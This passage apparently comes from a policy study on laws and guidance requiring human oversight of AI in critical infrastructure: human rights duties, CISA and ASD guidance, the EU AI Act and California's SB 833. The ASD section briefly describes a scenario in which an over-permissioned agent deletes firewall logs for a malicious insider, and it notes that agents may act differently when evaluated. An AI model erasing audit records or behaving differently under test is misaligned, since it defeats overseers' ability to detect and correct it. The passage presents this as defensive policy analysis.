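Amoroso nevertheless thinks the duty exists, and derives it from human rights law more generally. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states have positive obligations to minimise foreseeable risks to rights through regulation, as well as a duty not to violate those rights themselves.

1. AI systems make errors that even their developers cannot always predict or explain. When AI takes or informs decisions about people's rights, such errors are a foreseeable risk.
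2. People make mistakes too, but different ones. They understand what a decision means and can notice when it makes no sense, so they can catch errors that the system misses.
3. For now, no technical safeguard can replace this judgement.
4. A state that must contain the risk must therefore require human oversight.

The Framework Convention fits this reading, in Amoroso's view, because Article 16 requires parties to address AI's adverse effects on human rights adequately.

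The argument suits infrastructure fairly well because states' positive obligations have traditionally concerned hazardous industry and environmental threats. A waterworks that doses chemicals is closer to those than a program that scores loan applications is. Amoroso would accept review either before or after a decision, so the duty would not require a person to approve actions that take milliseconds before they happen.

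The third step is the weakest for a power grid or a chemical plant. Amoroso's example of an inadequate technical safeguard is AI that checks itself, but a separate shutdown system is a much stronger candidate because it can block some dangerous commands without understanding them and faster than a person could. The second step is partly an empirical claim about how often people catch errors, and Amoroso concedes that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of punishment can reduce oversight to rubber-stamping.

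The Court also normally leaves states some choice in how they meet their obligations, so a government could argue that good engineering is enough. A state that let AI run a dangerous plant with no adequate protection, human or technical, would probably be in breach, but it is less clear whether a state must always put a person in charge of the AI. The Court's rulings bind only members of the Council of Europe, and the United States, China, Japan and South Korea are not members. Amoroso points out, however, that other human rights bodies take a similar view of states' duty to prevent harm.

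### Guidance for operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is far more specific. It starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which is the protection of people and property from physical harm by equipment. It advises operators to limit how far AI actively controls infrastructure without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process.

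"Limit" is weaker than "forbid". The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice in a press release as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions (NSA, 2025). Neither version defines "critical". Swissgrid could therefore argue that activating control energy is routine enough for its autopilot, while a more cautious grid operator could cite the same guidance to require human approval for the same action.

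Several provisions concern what people need to know before they can intervene. Operators should keep an inventory of every AI component and anything that depends on one, and log the inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from staff and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who or what issued a command. Operators should also set safe ranges for the equipment and watch for signs that a model has become less accurate as the plant changes.

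CISA also wants them to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. This matters because faults are rare. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and a model catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, it will correctly flag 95 faults and raise 999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, so operators may well start to ignore the model even though it sounds accurate.

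The failsafe provisions deal with what happens when the AI fails or someone turns it off:

- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds for performance and safety below which the plant returns to its non-AI systems.
- Contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be disabled and leave control of this with the operator. This matters because some industrial devices now come with AI built in.
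- Operators should ask suppliers whether their products can work without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud.

The agencies also recommend designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Their main reason is security, since attackers could use an inward connection. These designs also help oversight, because an AI system that cannot reach the controllers cannot issue commands, and a person has to carry out its recommendations.

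The warning against letting language models make safety decisions appears under reliability in a table of risks. CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own and that it can make up plausible but false answers. Since "safety" here means physical safety, the warning does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records. Even if a person makes the final decision, a convincing false answer can mislead them, and the agencies list this among the possible harms.

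Language models have improved a lot in the year since. That weakens the first reason somewhat, but a model that is usually right can still be hard to trust with a chlorine valve if nobody can predict when it will be wrong. The guidance encourages operators to use tools that make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but calls it an open question whether these tools are adequate for operational technology.

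None of this is compulsory. The document imposes no requirements, and anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

### Guidance on AI agents

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agents built on language models and running in ordinary IT systems, and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology. It is also meant for infrastructure operators, because their sectors increasingly use agents.

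The general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Human approval comes on top of that. The guidance asks for it in these cases:

- Any high-impact action or output needs approval beforehand.
- Actions where a mistake would be costly need a review or approval checkpoint. The examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
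- Requests to delete logs or audit records go into quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved them.
- Where several agents work together, their agreement is enough for actions with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well.

Even agents that should only be doing low-risk work need approval for high-impact actions, because such work can lead to them. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Requiring approval to delete logs would have stopped the second action without delaying the first.

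The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They should sort the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Similarly, in Google's AI Operator, a separate control layer decides when the agent must wait for an engineer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and that good test results are therefore not a sufficient reason to remove the checkpoints.

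Taken literally, some of these checkpoints would create the same queues as approving every command on a grid. Many IT systems, for example, send data out of the network all day. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and also recommend lists of permitted tools, limits on the rate of actions and the ability to interrupt a task in progress. An operator could arguably satisfy the purpose of the advice, though not its exact wording, by approving a list of destinations in advance and having someone review only the exceptions.

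Under the May guidance, an agent in an IT system should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, although the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping unaffected functions running. For operational technology, CISA emphasises a return to conventional automation or manual control in the December guidance. The difference makes sense, because an agent that stops halfway through updating records is usually just a nuisance, while stopping a dosing controller can be dangerous. A utility that lets agents near its plant needs both the checkpoints and the fallback.

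### The common core and the gaps

| Duty | Where it appears | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Someone remains responsible | OECD, UNESCO, CISA, Australian Signals Directorate | People or organisations answer for what the AI does |
| People can override or stop the AI | OECD, Explanatory Report, CISA, Australian Signals Directorate | From a general ability to override to specific fallbacks and live interruption |
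| People review or approve important decisions | UNESCO, General Assembly, Explanatory Report, CISA, Australian Signals Directorate | Approval beforehand for high-impact actions by agents; elsewhere, often review before or after |
| Overseers have suitable training | Explanatory Report, CISA, Australian Signals Directorate | From general AI literacy to checking the AI against independent sensors |
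| The process can continue without the AI | CISA and, in part, Australian Signals Directorate | Conventional automation, manual control or reduced service |

States agree most widely that someone must remain responsible and that people should be able to intervene when it matters. China and Russia have accepted both points through UNESCO and the General Assembly. The United States and China have also agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The detailed duties come from a small group of Western allies. Even Japan and South Korea, which have their own AI laws, did not co-author either set of guidance.

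None of the texts specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene. CISA leaves each plant to work this out. The texts give no figures for staffing or workload either, so a utility could assign one reviewer to a job that needs three and still report that a human was in the loop.

The terms that trigger oversight are equally open to interpretation. "High-impact", "critical" and "significant" can each cover a few emergency commands or most of a control room's daily work, and no text lists the facilities that count as critical infrastructure. Two countries that sign the same text could therefore both comply with it while regulating entirely different equipment.

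The texts also give little guidance for cases where the operator makes the mistake. Engineers have long built interlocks, which block dangerous commands such as opening two valves that must never be open together. A rule that AI must always respond to its operator needs an exception for interlocks, and none of the texts states one.

Finally, hardly anyone checks compliance. UNESCO's members report on their own progress, and the Council of Europe treaty's oversight mechanisms will start work only when the treaty is in force. Neither set of agency guidance is backed by inspections or penalties, so a utility that ignores the advice faces consequences only if another law imposes them.

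## The European Union: oversight designed into safety components

The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, and to put suitable people in charge of it. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules start to apply to infrastructure on 2 December 2027. But a utility first has to work out whether its AI is high-risk, and on the European Commission's current reading, much of the AI in a control room is not.

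The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

### Which systems are high-risk

AI can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a gas appliance or an aircraft, or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex, on infrastructure, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

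A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to add that a part performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Providers set the intended purpose themselves, in their manuals, technical documents and sales material. They have less control over whether a part meets the failure test, which depends on what would happen if the AI went wrong.

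The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this definition for companies and regulators. They appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

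For infrastructure, the Commission would count AI as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure in one of six ways:

1. It detects situations that could directly lead to physical harm, such as a plant behaving abnormally.
2. It detects when maintenance or an inspection is due, if neglecting this could directly lead to harm.
3. It prevents harm, for example by blocking a process from starting when something is wrong.
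4. It controls or limits harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs.
5. It reduces the consequences of a dangerous condition, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. It controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

AI that only supports, informs, organises or optimises is outside the scope. So is AI used solely for cybersecurity, such as a decoy system that attracts hackers or a monitor that looks for intruders in a grid's data network. The Commission had little choice about excluding cybersecurity tools, because the Act's preamble already excludes them, even though a hacker who gets into a control system can cause physical damage.

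The Commission would also limit point 2 to AI systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 EU law on protecting essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the same system would therefore fall outside the scope when used by an organisation without this status. Suppliers may not know which customers have it, since a utility need not disclose its designation. The Commission says the utility can require a compliant system in its contract without explaining why.

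This condition is open to challenge. The Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention whether a government has designated the owner. A court could therefore hold that an undesignated waterworks is within the scope.

Finally, the Commission asks companies to consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. Its example is AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, which is not high-risk because the existing safety systems go on working without it. The draft does not specify how reliable a backup must be or how much it should count in the assessment. A separate shutdown system is more useful than a human overseer when a response is needed within milliseconds. But if the backup takes the AI out of the Act's scope, the utility no longer has to provide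 an overseer, and the backup may be the only protection left. A backup can also work as designed and still not prevent the harm, as when the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed despite automatic load shedding.

### Examples on both sides of the line

The Commission's examples show how it would apply these tests when the user is a critical entity.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
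| Digital infrastructure | Controlling the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing trouble tickets |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights; recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the network; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
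| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrolling a plant with robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage; detecting anomalies for an operator to check |

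AI that changes traffic lights can cause a crash if it fails, while AI that only analyses traffic does not change the lights. AI that forecasts electricity demand does not directly control the grid's equipment, and other systems handle the grid's core safety functions.

The two examples of grid anomaly detection are much harder to reconcile. Both tools look for unusual patterns in the same kind of data and leave the decision to a person. One is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions, while the other is not because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A supplier could probably change a product's classification by rewording its manual.

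They are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's general position that human involvement does not affect whether an Annex III use is high-risk, and that a provider cannot avoid the rules just by adding a person. In the outage example, the warning tool is not high-risk partly because it leaves the operator to switch loads instead of acting by itself.

Elsewhere the draft is inconsistent about what counts as direct protection. A real-time translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it helps drivers and the control centre understand each other. Forecasting grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals is not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that errors in the forecasts can affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. The draft excludes the traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it. The bridge can also run without its tool,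 but the Commission treats this as a sign that the tool is a safety component and compares it to an emergency button.

### AI that is dangerous only when it fails

Suppose a European waterworks installed a system like K-water's, which sets the coagulant dose, and the supplier advertised it as saving chemicals and labour. The system does not protect the pipes or tanks, so it seems to perform none of the six functions. But if it got the dose badly wrong, unsafe water could reach people's taps, so it looks like a safety component under the other half of the Act's definition.

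The European Commission accepts this reasoning in its chapter on products, using the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. In the infrastructure chapter, however, the Commission allows only the six functions. AI in a household boiler could therefore count as a safety component while AI that treats a city's drinking water does not.

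The July amendment makes this harder to defend. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of things like optimisation, automation and convenience, but under the next paragraph, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. The exclusion applies throughout the Act, so the exception presumably does too. The European Commission's introductory web page on the law, *AI Act*, also describes infrastructure safety components by what their failure could do to people's lives and health.

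Recital 55 of the Act's preamble gives the narrower test some support. It describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property. But under the recital either kind of protection is enough, whereas the Commission's main test requires protection of the infrastructure itself. A recital also cannot override an article. Unless the final guidelines or a court settle the point, the safer course for a waterworks is to treat its dosing AI as high-risk.

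The focus on physical integrity causes a similar problem on the grid. AI that contributed to a collapse like the Iberian one could endanger people who depend on electricity without damaging any equipment. The Commission says infrastructure is included in Annex III to prevent large-scale danger to life.

### What Article 14 makes providers build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the amendment left this article unchanged. A provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must suit the risks, the setting and the system's level of autonomy, and they must give the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

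Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For a grid controller, this might mean telling operators that developers never trained the model on fast voltage rises, and showing the model's recent errors beside its current output.

Under the Act, human overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The provider does not have to show that people resist the bias, and experimental evidence is needed to tell whether they do.

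The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. An alarm that shows "risk 0.8" is of little use to someone who does not know whether this means an 80% chance of failure or a position on an arbitrary scale. The provider must consider the tools and methods available for interpreting the output.

Human overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An operator can ignore a recommendation, but whether they can undo a direct command depends on the equipment. They can close a valve again but cannot take a chemical back out of the water, so for some processes they must be able to override the command before it takes effect.

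Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The provider may not know which state is safe at a given plant. A supplier that sells the same controller to fifty plants, for example, cannot tell which of them have a conventional controller ready to take over. It would have to identify a suitable fallback for the deployer to implement, and the two would have to test it together.

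The article does not require human approval before an infrastructure system acts. Its closest rule requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, but that rule does not apply to utilities. Baum and Laux argue that a human on the loop can be enough.

The article also sets no response time, so a system may have all five features and still leave the operator too little time to act. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, and that the provider must add preset limits or an automatic shutdown. That is the sensible reading, but only the word "effectively" supports it.

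How strictly the oversight requirement applies will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether operators notice a fault in time to press it takes something like an experiment. Most providers of AI for infrastructure will presumably prefer the checklist, since they assess their own compliance. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the Act can require an outside assessor.

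### What deployers must do

Article 26 contains the deployer's duties, and the July amendment did not change them either. A utility that uses high-risk AI must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
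- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work

The utility remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no ratio that would forbid assigning one person to oversee six systems. The requirement for "necessary support" might mean adding a second person when the workload is too high, but a regulator would have to argue this case by case.

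Suspending AI that helps keep a grid stable can itself cause harm, so a utility should prepare for the duty to suspend a risky system as much as it prepares the stop button. It should work out its fallback before it starts using the AI.

The amendment weakened a more general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. This makes little difference to the people who oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary training. The change matters more for operators who use a forecasting tool outside the high-risk rules.

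Infrastructure also gets three exemptions from duties that apply in most other areas of Annex III:

- Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They do not have to do this for infrastructure systems.
- Under Article 49, providers register most Annex III systems in an EU database. They register infrastructure systems at national level instead.
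- Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. This right does not extend to decisions based on infrastructure AI.

The exemptions are understandable, because a list of the AI systems that protect a country's grid would interest an attacker, and a command to a circuit breaker is rarely a decision about an individual. But they make it harder for outsiders to find out which utilities use such AI and how well they oversee it. Regulators will have to rely more on inspections and incident reports. The Act sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents.

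### The timetable, and systems already in use

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

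The rules apply to systems on the market or in use before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned electricity company could therefore keep an old system indefinitely, while a city department that runs its own waterworks could not. Whether a city-owned company could do so may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

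The exemption covers a whole type and model, including units that the supplier has not yet sold. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one AI shutdown controller in November 2027 could still sell the same model to private utilities in 2035 without meeting Article 14, provided the design had not changed.

That is a large gap in a sector where equipment often stays in place for decades. It also gives suppliers a reason to bring products to market before the deadline and avoid redesigning them later, even if a new design would be easier to oversee. But software rarely goes unchanged for that long, and a security update might require deeper changes. It is less clear whether retraining a model on a plant's latest data changes its design. If it does, many AI systems would lose the exemption within a few years.

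### Is the scope too narrow, and who takes the blame?

The European Commission bases its case for a narrow scope on product safety law, which concerns whether a particular product or component is safe to sell. It wants the high-risk rules to cover AI that affects safety without burdening everything else. It applies the same approach to infrastructure, so it looks at whether the AI system itself has a protective function. Grid codes and water regulations continue to govern the operation as a whole.

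There is a good practical argument for this. A tool that warns of outages can help operators even if it is sometimes wrong, and heavy paperwork might discourage a utility from buying it. The Commission points out that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. If the tool misses a real problem, operators should in principle be no worse off than without it.

However, that is true only as long as operators keep watching the grid themselves. If they come to rely on the warnings, they will take silence from the tool as reassurance, and a missed warning can do real harm. Article 14's provision on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations. But under the draft guidelines, Article 14 would not cover most infrastructure tools of this kind, so the operators most exposed to the bias would often lack the Act's protection against it.

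Another objection concerns the systems that the Act does cover. Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden and wrote a commentary on Article 14, doubts that putting a person in the loop by itself makes decisions safer. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which summarises her views, describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. She calls this setting the human up for failure. She thinks people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, and that their presence should not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

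Fink's examples come from public authorities such as tax offices and border agencies, where an official can at least give the affected person a hearing. A control-room operator usually has no such person to hear. The operator mostly checks outputs, which Fink thinks people do badly, and often has to do so against a deadline. Her objection is therefore, if anything, stronger for infrastructure.

The Act partly answers this by making oversight one of several requirements, alongside risk management, accuracy and robustness. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied, so the overseer is not meant to be the only safeguard. Leiden University reports that Fink judges whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Article 26 explicitly requires authority, along with competence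 and training, which should help with understanding. It covers the working environment much less, mainly through the words "necessary support".

The Act also leaves room for providers to shift the burden of oversight to deployers and their operators. Because a provider can meet Article 14 by identifying measures for the deployer to take, it could write in the manual that an operator must monitor every output at all times. A utility that deploys the system must follow the manual, so it assigns someone to the task. When that person misses an error, both companies can cite the instruction. The Act's fines are aimed at companies rather than individual employees, but an employer can still blame the operator. A regulator could prevent much of this by treating an instruction that nobody can follow as a failure of the provider's design.

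### AI agents

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so the same questions about purpose and failure apply. An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity would probably fall outside the scope under the Commission's six functions. If it can also trigger a safe stop when the pressure becomes dangerous, it performs a safety function.

Many agents run on general-purpose products that nobody designed for infrastructure. According to the European Commission, such a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

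If the provider does exclude them and a utility still connects the agent to its shutdown system, the utility has changed the intended purpose. It legally becomes the provider and must meet Article 14 itself. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must normally supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility would then have to design human oversight for an agent that it did not build and may not be able to examine.

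Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the rules. If one agent reads the sensors, another diagnoses the fault and a third triggers the shutdown, the European Commission would treat them as a single system because their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents, but the Commission would deny this exemption to an agent that is part of a larger high-risk system. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use in infrastructure, since AI that directly protects a plant does more than prepare for someone else's decision.

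This approach works best when the provider knows in advance how the agents will fit together. An agent that chooses its own tools may combine them in ways no manual describes. The Act's reliance on intended purpose then becomes a weakness, because the agent may influence safety equipment even though neither its provider nor the utility intended it to.

The five abilities that Article 14 requires for human overseers are also harder to provide when the system is an agent. One instruction can lead to dozens of steps, and by the time an operator disagrees with the third, the agent may have completed ten more that depend on it. Stopping the agent halfway could leave one valve in a pair open and the other closed. A provider would need to show the operator the plan as well as each result, and make sure the agent can stop safely at any point.

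The Act requires safeguards to match the system's autonomy, so an agent that acts alone for an hour should have stronger ones than a model that adjusts a single valve. These safeguards could be approval checkpoints or limits that people set in advance. The Act does not list the actions for which an agent needs approval, unlike the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements, and could use them to explain whether an agent needs checkpoints or preset limits.

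## The United States: voluntary guidance and California's prior-approval bill

No general federal law in the United States requires a private company to keep a person in charge of the AI that helps run its infrastructure. Federal agencies recommend it, and some sector regulators have their own rules. California's Senate Bill 833 (SB 833) came closest to a general duty. It would have required prior approval, meaning that a person would have to approve each action before an AI system carried it out. The bill covered only state agencies, had a wide exception, and failed in 2026. Montana has a law on AI-controlled infrastructure, but it requires a written policy rather than a human overseer.

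### What federal agencies recommend

The most detailed federal advice is the voluntary guidance on operational technology that CISA and its foreign partners published in December 2025. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, had issued a broader voluntary framework in November 2024. It recommended practices for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, and advised operators to establish appropriate human oversight.

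President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the agency responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of using AI there, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration has put more emphasis on adoption. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to integrate AI into their daily operations, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The plan cannot compel private companies to do this, and they make up 80% of infrastructure owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*.

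These companies' binding duties mostly come from laws that do not mention AI. Electricity and nuclear regulators have rules about who may work in a control room, and state utility laws require safe and reliable service. A company that ignored CISA's advice and then had an accident might also face a negligence claim, in which the advice could help show what a careful operator would have done. As of December 2025, Congress had enacted only one AI law, on sexual images published without consent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025).

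The infrastructure proposals of 2026 were mainly about attackers. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make CISA update its outdated cybersecurity plans for all 16 infrastructure sectors. Better defences would help an overseer, since a hacker who controls an operator's screen can hide what the AI is doing, but they would not ensure that a utility has anyone checking its AI.

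### Whether Washington will let the states go further

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also called for federal legislation to override these laws, with exceptions for certain kinds, including laws on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

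SB 833 would have fitted that exemption because it dealt only with AI that state agencies use. A duty on private utilities would have less protection. The exemption applies only to the proposed legislation, so it does not stop the task force from suing. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the duties it imposes remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

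In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). For infrastructure, the cybersecurity title of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and have Homeland Security reach out to small and rural operators. Other parts of the title deal with open-source software and the security of AI models and data centres.

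In September the two introduced one part of the draft as a bill. It would require large developers of frontier AI to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These duties apply to the company that builds a model, but human oversight in a control room also requires duties for the utility that connects the model to its pumps. If Congress blocked state laws without creating duties for utilities itself, only voluntary guidance and sector regulators' requirements would remain.

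### The Carnegie Endowment's case for acting early

In a December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is putting safeguards in place. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. An AI failure at a bank might produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system could leave people without power or water.

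AI in turn depends on critical infrastructure, including electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could disable an AI tool just when operators need it to restore the grid. The authors had warned in 2024 about society's reliance on a handful of cloud companies, and see the same concentration in AI. If many utilities used one company's model, a single fault could affect them all, and each control room would look for the cause separately.

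Their remedies apply established ways of reducing the risk of new technology in critical systems. They direct these proposals to every branch of federal and state government, as well as to companies and non-governmental bodies, and urge action now. They argue that reversing course could be prohibitively expensive once utilities have built their operations around AI. They think the current investment boom can bear the cost of making systems more resilient.

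The argument about timing is convincing for human oversight in particular. A waterworks that is installing AI can keep its manual controls and keep training people to use them. Five years later it may have removed the controls and lost the staff, and it would have to pay for both again. But the study's main aim is resilience, which differs slightly from oversight. A plant that automatically returns to conventional controls when its AI fails is resilient even if nobody was watching the AI.

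The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, also focuses on resilience. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Some would enable AI-based cyber defences in operational technology. Such defences may well be necessary against attackers who use AI, but they would also give operators another fast system to oversee.

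### How SB 833 grew and shrank

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as a statement of the Legislature's intent to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure without human oversight. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 833*, he replaced this in March with duties for state agencies. An agency in charge of critical infrastructure would have to ensure that a person monitored its AI in real time and approved any plan or action before the AI carried it out. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June.

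McNerney's press release, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, said the bill would be the first such law in the nation. But the bill did not cover most of the nation's infrastructure, or even most of California's. The Senate's analysis discussed an AI tool that searches technical documents at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but the plant belongs to PG&E, a private company that the bill did not cover. California ISO, which runs the state's grid, was probably not covered either, because it is a non-profit corporation. The state does run highways, emergency services and a large network of dams, pumps and canals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) also lists AI that the state's transport department uses to time traffic signals in pilot areas, and a system that helps the state's fire service spot wildfires.

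For ten days in July the bill reached further. A version dated 7 July would have required reports of serious AI incidents from any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure, which could include private companies. The reportable events included deaths, serious injuries, disruptions of more than an hour, and failures that needed manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service. The deadlines were:

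- four hours for an ongoing, urgent threat to public health or safety
- 24 hours for a death or serious injury
- 72 hours for a significant disruption or a data breach
- 14 days for anything else

Each report would have had to describe the human oversight in place and how well it had worked. This information would have been valuable because hardly anyone collects it. The category for manual intervention would also have included cases in which people prevented the harm.

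The drafting was weaker. An event counted as detected on the first business day when the operator knew or should have known of it. Read literally, this definition would have delayed the start of the four-hour reporting period for a Saturday emergency until Monday. The maximum penalty was $500 for every seven days of delay, so withholding a report for a year would have cost a company at most about $26,000.

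Technology companies and business groups, led by the trade association TechNet, objected to the reporting rules. They argued that the state might fail to protect trade secrets and security information, that it was unclear who had to report, and that short deadlines would distract companies from dealing with incidents. McNerney agreed to remove the rules because of these concerns and possible conflicts with other bills. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved the bill 15 to 0.

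The final version, dated 17 July, kept monitoring and prior approval, with a new exception. It also expanded the list of example sectors from six to 16, including dams, water and nuclear facilities. The March version had already required training, an annual assessment and a summary of the findings. The final version made designated employees responsible for the assessment and set out the duties in more detail:

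- Each agency had to designate at least one employee to run its oversight arrangements.
- The Department of Technology had to develop training in AI safety and risk management, which these employees would take every year.
- They also had to assess their agency's AI systems annually, looking at compliance, performance and safety, and at risks such as mass casualties or property damage above $500,000. They had to identify any changes the oversight arrangements needed.
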